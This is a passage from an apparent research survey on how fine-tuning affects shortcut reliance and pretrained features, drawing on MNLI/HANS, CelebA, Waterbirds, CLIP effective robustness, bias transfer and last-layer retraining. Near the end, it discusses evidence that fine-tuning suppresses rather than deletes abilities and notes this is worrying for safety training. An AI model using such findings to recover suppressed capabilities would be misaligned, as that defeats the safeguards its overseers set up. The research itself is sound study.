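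|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 50.5 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 52.8 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 59.4 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 75.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 87.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 90.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 96.0 |

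All four models did much better on the counterexamples after six passes over the training data, while their MNLI accuracy rose by at most 1.5 points. Bandel and colleagues conclude that models start using the overlap shortcut early in training and later stop.

That conclusion is too favorable to BERT-base. Reliance on overlap is measured as the entailment score minus the non-entailment score, and by this measure BERT-base improved the most, from 93.7 to 18.5. But much of the drop came from getting entailment pairs wrong. Its mean score is still close to chance, and $d'$, which measures how well it tells the two kinds of pair apart, is about 0.13 after one pass and 0.14 after six. Longer training made BERT-base less likely to answer "entailment" when the words matched, without making it noticeably better at the task. The other three models did get better at the task, RoBERTa-base the most.

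Tu and colleagues measured accuracy after every pass. BERT-base's MNLI accuracy leveled off after about three passes, when people usually stop, but its HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth. To find out why, they tracked the training loss on the non-entailment pairs in MNLI with at least 80% overlap. This loss took more than 15 passes to get close to zero, far longer than the average loss.

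BERT must have learned something more general from the pairs than their individual labels. Memorizing the pairs could drive that loss to zero, but it wouldn't explain why accuracy on held-out pairs of the same kind also kept rising until about the tenth pass, compared with about the fifth for MNLI as a whole. Long training doesn't seem to help without the counterexamples. When Tu and colleagues removed high-overlap pairs, the resulting models ended up near chance on HANS, though those models had presumably also trained for up to 20 passes.

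The benefit is smaller on other tasks. In Bandel and colleagues' paraphrase experiments, five more passes over QQP raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy on the misleading PAWS pairs from 19.0% to only 23.9%. ELECTRA-large, another pretrained language model, improved from 23.9% to 42.0%, still below chance. On a question-answering challenge set, the extra passes made almost no difference.

### Differences between runs

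Random variation could easily be mistaken for an effect of training length. McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT runs all lasted three passes and differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of the output layer, but their accuracy on the general overlap counterexamples ranged from 5% to 55%. BERT-base's improvement from 3.6% to 43.5% would nearly fit inside that range. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because Bandel and colleagues used medians and all four models improved.

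McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit MNLI equally well, and that each fine-tuning run settles into a different one. Some of the 100 runs may also have been further along than others, since Tu and colleagues' BERT was still partway through its improvement on HANS after three passes. If that were the main reason, the range should narrow with longer training.

### When repeated counterexamples stop helping

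LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found cases in which longer training made models much worse on counterexamples. One of their datasets was CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The model decides whether a person's hair is blond, and gender is the shortcut. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, and non-blond people outnumber blond people by 5.7 to 1.

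Researchers commonly correct such a class imbalance in three ways. Subsetting discards images from the larger class until the two are equal in size. Upsampling keeps every image but draws from the smaller class more often. Upweighting multiplies the loss on the smaller class, here by 5.7. With upsampling and upweighting, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training on both CelebA and CivilComments, a set of online comments that a model classifies as toxic or not. By the end, it was no better than without balancing. Subsetting did not cause this collapse.

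LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting on the rare group, and a comparison of upsampling with subsetting supports them. Blond men make up 2.9% of the training examples under both methods, and both use the same number of distinct blond men. The main difference is that upsampling repeats blond men far more often than non-blond people. Over 20 passes of 162,770 draws each, it would show the model each blond man about 67 times and each non-blond person about 12 times. A model that has memorized those men can keep using gender for everyone else. Subsetting also makes each pass shorter, which may be a second reason it avoided the collapse.

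Discarding data can also do harm. In Waterbirds, only 184 training images show a landbird on water, and subsetting would cut these to about 56. LaBonte and colleagues did better there with a mixture, discarding some of the larger class and upsampling the smaller one to match. This gave the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (81.1%) and CivilComments (77.6%), while plain subsetting was best on CelebA (74.1%). Stopping early also seemed to prevent the collapse, but only with careful tuning.

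The CivilComments model was BERT, a language model, so the harm from long training isn't limited to images. MNLI's three classes are about equal in size, so training on it doesn't require repeating smaller groups more often than the rest.

### Effective robustness

Many image studies use a different measure, because accuracy on a shifted test set usually rises along with ordinary accuracy. Researchers have tested a large number of models on ImageNet and on ImageNetV2, a newer test set whose makers followed the original collection procedure as closely as they could. After a rescaling with $\text{logit}(a) = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, the two accuracies fall almost exactly on a straight line. A model's effective robustness is how far it lies above that line:

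$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{out}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}(f)), \qquad \beta(a) = \text{logit}^{-1}\big(A\,\text{logit}(a) + B\big).$$

*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) gives $A = 0.9225$ and $B = -0.4896$ for ImageNet and ImageNetV2.

CLIP, an OpenAI model pretrained on images and their captions, can classify a picture zero-shot by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a lemon". *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) measured its zero-shot accuracy as 76.6% on ImageNet and 70.5% on ImageNetV2. The logit of 0.766 is 1.186, and $0.9225 \times 1.186 - 0.4896 = 0.604$, which converts back to a predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy of 64.7%. CLIP's effective robustness is therefore $70.5 - 64.7 = 5.8$ points.

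After all of CLIP's weights were fine-tuned on ImageNet, it scored 86.2% on ImageNet and 76.8% on ImageNetV2. The line predicts 76.9% on ImageNetV2, so the effective robustness was gone, even though CLIP's accuracy there had risen by 6.3 points. A typical model that improved as much on ImageNet would have gained about 12 points, but CLIP gained only half of that because it started with an advantage. A model can therefore lose effective robustness, which is this advantage over models that learned only from ImageNet, without making more mistakes.

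### Image models during fine-tuning

Andreassen and colleagues calculated effective robustness after every pass through the data. Some of their models were pretrained on ImageNet and others on JFT, Google's internal collection of about 300 million images. They fine-tuned the models on ImageNet or on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small photographs in ten classes and has its own newer test set, CIFAR-10.1.

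Effective robustness rose, peaked partway through fine-tuning and then faded, while accuracy on both test sets kept improving. Networks without pretraining had no significant effective robustness at any point. The fade is more informative than the rise, because a model with a new output layer starts by guessing on both test sets and has no advantage until that layer learns to use the pretrained features.

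Longer fine-tuning seems to change what the models rely on. About 4.8% of ImageNet's test images were misclassified by every standard model. At its peak, the best JFT model got a tenth of these right. By the end of fine-tuning, its errors overlapped with those of standard models to a much more typical degree. This fits the idea that longer training moves a pretrained model towards the features a model learns from ImageNet alone, although it doesn't identify those features.

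Andreassen and colleagues froze the JFT models' features and trained only the output layer, so feature distortion can't explain why these models' effective robustness faded. The output layer must have come to weight the same features differently. In the two-feature regression, longer training acts like a weaker penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights, and something similar could be happening in the JFT models. With six smaller networks, effective robustness was about the same whether they trained the whole network or only the output layer.

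Larger networks and networks with more pretraining data generally had higher peaks. Fine-tuning on the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images gave more effective robustness than fine-tuning on 5,000 random ones, and the easiest images gave less. However, the hardest images also led to lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 itself. They may have improved effective robustness partly because CIFAR-10.1 is a somewhat harder test set and so resembles them more closely.

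None of the remedies that Andreassen and colleagues tried kept effective robustness high at high accuracy. Gradually removing the easy examples during training made no difference. They also mixed ImageNet images back in while fine-tuning an ImageNet model on CIFAR-10. The model's ImageNet accuracy then fell from 69% to 63%, compared with 39% without the added images. Its effective robustness faded just the same, so retaining most of its ImageNet accuracy evidently wasn't enough to prevent the loss.

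The model lost all its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 but kept some on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. ObjectNet shows household objects in varied scenes, and ImageNet-R contains sculptures, paintings and other renditions.

### Averaging the weights

Wortsman and colleagues found a remedy that works better, which they call WiSE-FT. They fine-tune a model as usual and then average its weights with the original ones:

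$$\theta = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pretrained}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}.$$

The table gives their results for CLIP with $\alpha = 0.5$. Effective robustness is calculated with Andreassen and colleagues' line. The last column averages accuracy over ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-R, a set of sketches, and a set of photographs that an older network had misclassified.

| CLIP | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Effective robustness | Five shifted sets |
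|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | 5.8 | 73.4 |
| Output layer fine-tuned | 85.2 | 75.8 | 0.3 | 72.6 |
| All weights fine-tuned | 86.2 | 76.8 | −0.1 | 68.6 |
| Average of first and third | 86.8 | 79.5 | 1.8 | 76.9 |

Across the five sets combined, fine-tuning all the weights lowered accuracy by nearly five points. The averaged model outperformed both of the models it was averaged from on ImageNet and on the shifted sets, though it recovered only part of the effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

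Averaging is easiest to explain when fine-tuning changes only the output layer, because averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two models' outputs. The zero-shot model is more confident on most of the shifted images and the fine-tuned model is more confident on ordinary ones, so the more accurate model tends to determine the combined prediction. When fine-tuning changes all the weights, there is less theory to explain why averaging works. Averaging two networks that started from unrelated random weights usually produces a useless network, but a model and its fine-tuned version are close enough for averaging to work.

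These experiments also suggest that the number of passes is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning has changed a model. Wortsman and colleagues trained one version of CLIP for ten passes at each of two learning rates. The results differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 points on the shifted sets. Neither stopping at different times nor adding a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights produced a model as good as the best averaged ones. As with BERT on MNLI, ordinary test accuracy would not have shown when to stop.

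### Later image studies

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned an image model on one of the six domains in DomainNet, such as photographs, clip art or quick drawings, and tested it on the others. Out-of-distribution scores rose, leveled off and stayed close to their maximum, though they declined slightly late in training, as did ordinary accuracy. Only adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand tiny changes designed to fool a model, clearly peaked and then fell. On one dataset, it reached about 25% at step 400 and ended at about 10%.

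Li and colleagues did not calculate effective robustness, so the contradiction is smaller than it seems. A model's accuracy on the other domains could level off, or even rise, while the model lost its advantage over models without pretraining.

Linear probing had the lowest out-of-distribution score of the seven methods, at 61%, and full fine-tuning had the highest, at 73%. Kumar and colleagues had earlier found nearly the reverse. But the 61% and 73% are peak scores during training, so they can't show which method's score falls more afterwards. Linear probing also depends on the pretrained model already having suitable features, and a model pretrained mostly on photographs may not have them for quick drawings.

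Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, found far larger losses. They took models that could already classify ImageNet, fine-tuned each for ten passes on one of eight related datasets, and measured how its average accuracy on the other seven changed. The table shows the change in percentage points for one architecture.

| Source of pretraining data | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | Averaged weights |
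|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | +1.3 | +0.7 | +3.6 |
| ImageNet-21K (14 million images) | −5.5 | −0.3 | +1.7 |
| OpenAI (400 million) | −38.0 | −2.0 | −18.1 |
| LAION-2B (2 billion) | −38.1 | −2.0 | −21.6 |

The models pretrained on the most data started with some of the highest accuracy on these datasets and ended with the lowest after full fine-tuning. Andreassen and colleagues had found that more pretraining data raises the peak of effective robustness, but a high peak evidently doesn't prevent a later drop. Linear probing was by far the safest method for the two models with the largest pretraining sets, but it did more harm than full fine-tuning to two older networks pretrained on ImageNet-1K. Its ranking therefore varies even within one benchmark.

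The size and timing of these losses make general damage to what the models had learned seem more likely than a gradual turn to shortcuts. Much of the loss came early in training, before the models had fully learned the new dataset, so stopping a little earlier would probably not prevent it. Hwang and colleagues also fine-tuned a LAION-2B model on small subsets of ImageNet's training set. With few images per class, its accuracy fell on the shifted sets and on ImageNet itself, at several learning rates and training lengths. A model that was swapping robust features for ImageNet's shortcuts should have improved on ImageNet.

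### Language models that learn to reason

Recent work on reasoning has produced both patterns. 

*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) tracks two models during fine-tuning. Their accuracy on out-of-distribution problems peaked early, in one example a fifth of the way through, then declined while in-distribution accuracy kept rising. Their loss on the out-of-distribution problems fell for about 100 steps, then rose and ended higher than it began. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) report the same pattern in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*. They also found that later reinforcement learning usually restored the lost accuracy without exceeding the early peak.

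By contrast, *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports a dip and then a recovery in performance outside mathematics for three base models fine-tuned on long worked solutions to mathematics problems. After one pass through the data, the models generalized poorly to other subjects. Over eight passes, their scores on several benchmarks for science, coding and following instructions fell, recovered and ended above those of the base models. Researchers who stopped after one pass could have mistaken the dip for the final result.

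*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) separates the effect of more passes from the effect of more examples by holding the number of updates fixed. On hard mathematics and science questions, two models did better with more passes over fewer worked solutions than with fewer passes over more of them. These benchmarks test whether a model can solve a problem, so a higher score could come from better reasoning, better formatting or less reliance on a shortcut.

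### What could reconcile the results

The MNLI and ImageNet results would still conflict if both were measured by effective robustness. Between the third and tenth passes, BERT's MNLI accuracy hardly changed while its HANS accuracy rose. Any line that predicted HANS accuracy from MNLI accuracy would have given about the same prediction throughout, so BERT's effective robustness would have increased, whereas that of the image models fell.

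One likely reason is that MNLI contains counterexamples that a model can learn from late in training. After a single pass, BERT-base already answered "entailment" to nearly every overlapping pair, so its accuracy on the non-entailed ones could hardly fall further, and it still had several hundred counterexamples to learn from. ImageNet probably has few training images that would teach a model about sketches or sculptures. A model that learned to recognize these in pretraining can lose that ability, and further passes over ImageNet do little to preserve it. In CelebA and CivilComments, however, counterexamples stopped helping once the model had trained on them too many times. The explanation is fairly strong for MNLI because of Tu and colleagues' removal experiment, but it is mostly conjecture for ImageNet.

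How similar the test data is to the data from each stage of training may matter too. ImageNetV2 is so similar to ImageNet that fine-tuning teaches nearly everything the test requires, so pretraining may add little by the end of fine-tuning. ObjectNet and ImageNet-R contain more that only pretraining could have taught, which would explain why some effective robustness remains on them. Andreassen and colleagues say they don't know the reason.

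Direct measurements of distance only partly support this idea. Hwang and colleagues found that models generally lost more accuracy on ImageNet when the fine-tuning dataset was farther from it, but distance did not consistently predict accuracy on the other shifted sets. In Li and colleagues' experiments, models fine-tuned on photographs, the domain closest to pretraining, scored 64% on the other domains, while those fine-tuned on quick drawings scored 72%.

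## Does fine-tuning overwrite pretrained features or only reweight them?

When a fine-tuned model stops acting on a feature, either the feature is gone or the model still computes it but gives it less weight. A challenge set can't distinguish the two. To undo the change, the model has to relearn a lost feature, but a small adjustment may be enough if it still computes the feature.

"Amount" here mainly means the number of distinct examples, but studies of models' internals have mostly varied the learning rate or training length.

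### How long an inherited bias lasts

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, deliberately biased an image network and measured how much fine-tuning data they needed to remove the bias. They trained the network from scratch to classify the faces in CelebA as men or women, so that its features would carry a lot of information about gender. They also trained three control networks to detect hats, bangs and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all the weights of each network to detect one of 11 other attributes, such as earrings or bags under the eyes.

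A network that associates eye bags with men will wrongly detect them in men more often than in women. The researchers therefore measured bias as a difference in false positive rates,

$$P(\hat{y}=1 \mid y=0,\ \text{woman}) - P(\hat{y}=1 \mid y=0,\ \text{man}),$$

where $y$ is 1 if the face has the attribute and $\hat{y}$ is the network's answer. After fine-tuning on 1,024 images, the gender network was no more biased than the most biased control on seven of the 11 attributes. It was more biased on earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eye bags.

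Repeats of the experiment for earrings and eye bags used between 16 and about 130,000 images. The extra bias from gender pretraining disappeared at around 512 images for earrings and around 4,096 for eye bags. Larger samples presumably also meant more update steps, so the experiment doesn't show that the number of images alone was responsible.

Only the bias inherited from pretraining disappears. On the full dataset, the gender network, the control and a network without pretraining were equally accurate and equally biased. This is presumably because all three had learned the correlations in CelebA itself, as the two-feature regression would predict.

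Models were more likely to inherit bias when an attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data, and when gender was more salient than the attribute. To measure salience, Wang and Russakovsky trained a network on images in which gender and the attribute coincided exactly, then checked which of the two it had learned better. A regression on 22 observations gave an effect of 2.19 for correlation (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 3.85) and 1.30 for salience (0.27 to 2.34). The intervals are wide, but the result fits Lovering and colleagues' account, since a strong correlation means few counterexamples and salience is close to extractability. Earrings are more salient than eye bags and less correlated with gender, which may be why they needed only an eighth as much data.

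The composition of the data mattered at least as much as its size. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned MoCo, a network pretrained on unlabeled images, on 1,024 faces. They varied the share of women among the faces with eye bags in the fine-tuning data, while in the test data that share was 20%. AUC is the chance that the network ranks a random face with eye bags above a random face without them.

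| Women among fine-tuning faces with eye bags | AUC | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 |

Going from 20% to 30% cut the bias almost in half without lowering AUC. Reweighting existing images instead of collecting new ones had a smaller effect, moving the bias from −0.45 to −0.34. However, much of the original −0.46 probably came from the fine-tuning data, where eye bags were correlated with being male, and not from MoCo's pretraining. The experiment therefore shows that the composition of the fine-tuning data largely controls the final bias, but it is weaker evidence that a small change in composition erases a bias inherited from pretraining.

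A more direct test of pretraining used pictures of household objects from Dollar Street, a more geographically diverse collection than ImageNet, whose pictures come mostly from richer countries. When 10% of the 128 fine-tuning images came from Dollar Street, networks pretrained on ImageNet reached 8.4% accuracy on Dollar Street, against 13.1% for a network with more diverse pretraining. Swapping in about 13 more Dollar Street images, which raised their share to 20%, brought the ImageNet networks to 21.7%.

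### Biases that survive fine-tuning

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, found biases that were much harder to remove. In their main experiment, they added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog pictures, trained a network on the modified dataset and fine-tuned it on other datasets. They then measured how often adding the square made the network misclassify a picture it had previously got right. They repeated the test with more natural shortcuts, and compared fine-tuning only the last layer with fine-tuning every layer.

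| Inherited shortcut | Fine-tuning data | Last layer trained | All layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | No squares | Persists | Persists, but weaker |
| Yellow square | Squares equally common in every class | Partly persists | Disappears |
| People indicate a dog, not a cat | Cats and dogs without people | Persists | Persists |
| Men look old, women look young | Equal numbers of each sex and age | Persists | Persists |
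| Chain-like pattern indicates a fence | CIFAR-10, which has no fences | Persists | Persists |

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze layers. Freezing explains the second row, where the bias survived only if most of the network was frozen, but it can't explain the other rows, where the bias survived even when every layer could change.

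In three of those rows, the fine-tuning data never contained the shortcut, so by the orthogonality lemma, fine-tuning would do little to reduce the network's reliance on it. Even a network fine-tuned on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images made skewed predictions when the researchers overlaid a chain-like pattern on the test images, while a network trained only on CIFAR-10 did not. Wang and Russakovsky's fine-tuning data, by contrast, always contained both men and women.

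The result for age is harder to explain. Salman and colleagues pretrained a network on 10,000 faces in which 80% of the old people were men and 80% of the young people were women. They then fine-tuned all its layers to predict age on 10,000 other faces, with 2,500 for each combination of age and gender, so that the two were no longer correlated. The network remained more sensitive to gender than one pretrained on balanced faces, even though the fine-tuning set was as large as the pretraining set and larger than the 4,096-image set that removed the extra bias for eye bags.

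One possible reason is that this network had already learned to use gender for judging age, which was also its fine-tuning task. Wang and Russakovsky's network had learned to recognize gender but not to connect it with eye bags. The networks and training settings also differed, so this explanation is only a guess.

The evidence from the yellow squares is limited in two other ways. The bias that survived fine-tuning had no clear relation to how often the square had appeared in pretraining, although networks that had seen it more often were more sensitive to it before fine-tuning. Most results also come from one architecture, ResNet-18, and other architectures lost more of the bias when all their layers were fine-tuned.

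### Retraining only the last layer

Suppose a network's features contain a core signal of size $a_c$ and a shortcut signal of size $a_s$, and its last layer gives them weights $v_c$ and $v_s$. When the two disagree, the network follows the core feature if

$$v_c a_c > v_s a_s.$$

Fine-tuning can completely change a model's behaviour without changing its features. If both signals have size 1, changing their weights from (1.1, 1) to (1, 1.1) reverses every answer on a challenge set where the two signals conflict. A probe on the features would give the same results before and after.

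Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether this happens in practice. They fine-tuned pretrained models as usual on data with a shortcut. They then froze every layer except the last, which they replaced with a new one trained on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from every group. This method is called deep feature reweighting. The table gives accuracy before and after retraining, for ImageNet-pretrained networks on the two image datasets and BERT on the two text datasets.

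| Dataset | Shortcut | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MNLI | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | Mentions of groups | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

A new last layer raised worst-group accuracy in every case, so the frozen features must still have contained information about the core feature. Average accuracy fell because the shortcut helps on most examples. The gain was smallest on MNLI, where group DRO, which trains the whole model to do well on its worst group, reached 77.7%. The features may therefore have lost, or never contained, some of what that task needs.

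Kirichenko and colleagues also changed the inputs instead of the network. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in every picture. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures but 94% when they replaced the background with plain gray. A network trained on balanced data scored 94.7% on the gray pictures. The two networks therefore recognized birds almost equally well, although the first relied much more on the background.

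The core information might have survived from pretraining, or the network might have learned it during fine-tuning. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* by retraining the last layer of networks that had not been fine-tuned. Pretraining had supplied nearly everything needed for Waterbirds. An ImageNet network reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy this way, compared with 92.9% after fine-tuning, and a larger network reached 94.0% without fine-tuning and 94.3% with it.

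On CelebA, satellite images and chest X-rays, fine-tuning improved the result for every network. Where ordinary fine-tuning on data with a shortcut made a difference, it made the core feature easier to decode. It did not consistently strengthen the shortcut. On CelebA, gender became harder to decode from many of the networks, even though they used it to classify hair.

Training length had little effect on how much core information a new last layer could recover. Some methods that give rare groups or classes more weight did badly unless training stopped early, a pattern similar to the collapse that LaBonte and colleagues observed. But after Izmailov and colleagues retrained the last layer, networks trained to the end did about as well as those stopped early. The researchers suggest that late training gives the shortcut more weight without removing the core feature. If so, the collapse on rare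 groups comes largely from the last layer.

Special training methods such as group DRO also seem to work mainly through the last layer. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. With a new last layer, the ordinarily trained model reached 91.1% and the group DRO model reached 90.0%.

Retraining only the last layer has limits. Standard ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture. When shape and texture indicate different classes, a ResNet-50 follows shape only 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this figure to 34.0% by retraining the last layer on images whose texture had been made uninformative, while training the whole network on such images gave 81.4%. The last layer evidently received some information about shape, but far too little to match full training. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer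 Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that a network can discard important attributes before its last layer. They trained a new classifier on features from all the layers and got higher worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks, so a feature missing from the last layer may still exist in earlier ones.

### Wrappers around old capabilities

Researchers don't know exactly what an ordinary pretrained model could do before fine-tuning. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, avoided this problem by building known capabilities into a small Transformer, which they pretrained on strings of letters from an artificial grammar. One task was to count how often a given letter occurred, usually "a" and sometimes "b". They then fine-tuned the model to count only "b".

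In some fine-tuning datasets, every string contained exactly one more "b" than "a", so a model could find the number of "b"s by counting "a" and adding one. When "b" had made up only 0.1% of the letters the model had to count in pretraining, the fine-tuned model did well only on strings where this shortcut worked. When "b" had made up 30%, the model learned to count "b" directly, as long as the shortcut failed on some fine-tuning strings. Pretraining had made the count of "b" easier to use, so the model needed less evidence against the shortcut.

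Models that took the shortcut gave wrong answers when asked to count "a". But they seemed to be computing $g(f(x))$, where $f$ is the old ability to count "a" and $g$ is a small change on top, such as adding one. Jain and colleagues call $g$ a wrapper. If this account is right, removing the wrapper should bring the old ability back.

To find the wrapper, they calculated which neurons most harmed performance on the old task and set those neurons to zero. In models fine-tuned at the lower of two learning rates, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count "a" and reduced accuracy on the new task. The researchers used the old task to choose the neurons, so the search itself supplied some information, but removing so few neurons could hardly create the ability to count.

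Other tests also suggested that the model kept its ability to count "a"s after fine-tuning. Linear probes could usually still decode the number of "a"s from its middle layers. In a variant of the experiment, the model had learned several symbols that all meant "count". After fine-tuning with one symbol, it could no longer count "a"s when prompted with that symbol, but it could still do so perfectly with the others, as long as "b" had been common enough in pretraining. A test that used only the first symbol would have suggested that the ability was gone.

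Jain and colleagues also worked with 91-million-parameter language models pretrained on simple children's stories. The models could follow instructions to include a feature such as a plot twist, and the researchers fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. In one version, they removed every story with a twist and added the instruction "Twist" to stories without one. They then trained the models on stories with twists again and compared them with a model that had never seen a twist in pretraining. The table shows the share of generated stories that contained a twist, according to an automatic classifier.

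| Training steps on stories with twists | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to avoid twists | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Both models started at 12%, so their behaviour didn't show which one had once been able to write twists. That model recovered much faster, although the other eventually caught up. This is good evidence that fine-tuning suppressed the ability rather than deleting it. That is worrying if the same is true of safety training. However, the models were very small, and writing a twist may be easier to suppress than to delete because it depends on many other storytelling skills.

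### Which layers change

If fine-tuning mostly adds to pretrained features, the later layers should change most. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, measured how much each layer's representations changed in 15 language models with 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In 189 of 190 ordinary fine-tuning runs, representations changed more in layers closer to the output. The final layer accounted for 42% of the total change in BERT-base and 99% in GPT-2.

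This may be partly because later layers receive larger updates. Billa tested this by rescaling every update so that each layer's weights changed by the same proportion. The pattern survived in 10 of 12 cases for BERT, OPT and GPT-2, but in only 2 of 8 for Pythia and CodeGen, which process information within each layer in a different order. Larger updates therefore explain the pattern in some models but not in others.

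The overall amount of change depends heavily on how one measures it. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned the 26-layer Gemma 3 1B on up to 2,000 MNLI pairs and compared its activations before and after. Chopra also passed both sets of activations through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Ideally, each direction corresponds to one concept. The table gives cosine similarities, where 1 means no change in direction.

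| MNLI pairs | Activations, layer 22 | Dictionary, layer 7 | Dictionary, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.971 | 0.909 | 0.740 |
| 800 | 0.966 | 0.900 | 0.678 |
| 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |

The activations barely changed direction, but the mixture of dictionary items in layer 22 changed a great deal. More than half of that change came in the first 400 examples, and the mixture kept changing with more. This doesn't necessarily mean the model lost information. The dictionary was fitted to the original model, so a small shift in the activations could switch many items on or off without destroying the information they represent.

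In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) connected changes in particular layers to errors. They took image networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained some layers on clean data, where the shortcut was uninformative, and others on skewed data, where it nearly always matched the label. They trained the parts side by side so that each could adapt to the others. The table gives a ResNet-18's error rates on clean Waterbirds pictures. The two middle figures follow from the relative contributions the paper reports.

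| Earlier layers trained on | Last layer trained on | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | Clean data | 2.1% |
| Clean data | Skewed data | About 2.2% |
| Skewed data | Clean data | About 7.4% |
| Skewed data | Skewed data | 18.2% |

From such comparisons they define two quantities. Let $E(\text{earlier}, \text{last})$ be the error when the earlier layers and the last layer have trained on the data named. Then

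$$\text{encoding} = E(\text{skewed}, \text{skewed}) - E(\text{clean}, \text{skewed}),$$

$$\text{forgetting} = E(\text{skewed}, \text{clean}) - E(\text{clean}, \text{clean}).$$

Encoding is how much the earlier layers increase the last layer's reliance on the shortcut. Forgetting is how much they degrade the core feature for a last layer that uses it. Here, encoding is about 16 points and forgetting is about 5.

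Training only the last layer on skewed data did almost no harm. The earlier layers must first make the background prominent enough to be worth using, which corresponds to raising $a_s$ in the inequality above. This qualifies the idea that shortcuts depend only on the last layer's weights. But replacing the last layer still removed about two-thirds of the extra error, much as deep feature reweighting does. Both findings are compatible with Izmailov and colleagues' result that backgrounds did not become consistently easier to decode, because a signal can grow even if a probe could already decode it well.

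Tsoy and Konstantinov located these effects more precisely by moving the boundary between clean and skewed layers. The networks encoded a simple watermark in the early or middle layers, but encoded gender in CelebA mainly in the layers just before the last. Forgetting was much more concentrated, with the last layer accounting for 67% to 88% of it across three datasets and four architectures when shortcuts nearly always matched the label. Replacing the last layer undoes that share, so "forgetting" is a misleading word for it. Only the remaining 12% to 33% reflects damage to the features.

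### When features are really lost

A core feature can be missing because the network never learned it. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks without pretraining on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to recognize in the bottom half. When the digit matched the label in every image, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer could still decode the bottom half well if it showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it showed a car or a truck. Breaking the correlation in 1% of the images made the cars and trucks decodable too. Pretraining should make this failure rarer, because a pretrained network may already recognize cars and trucks.

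Whether fine-tuning removes a pretrained feature seems to depend on the learning rate and on whether the feature remains useful. In Jain and colleagues' counting experiments, probes had noticeably more trouble decoding the number of "a"s only when fine-tuning used the higher learning rate and "b" had been rare in pretraining. Relearning also took longer when "b" had been rare, about 3,000 steps compared with 100 to 1,000 when it had been more common. A model that had never specialized in "a" needed about 4,500 steps, so the old ability still gave some advantage.

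A second Transformer behaved similarly. The researchers wrote a short program that counts "a" and compiled it into the model's weights with a software library called Tracr, which made it easy to see which letters the model attended to. When they fine-tuned the model to count "b" at a low learning rate, it kept attending to "a". At a higher rate, its attention changed only if the fine-tuning data lacked the shortcut. With the shortcut present, counting "a" still helped the model reach the answer, so removing that ability would have had little benefit. Fine-tuning data that contains a shortcut can therefore preserve an old capability better than data without one.

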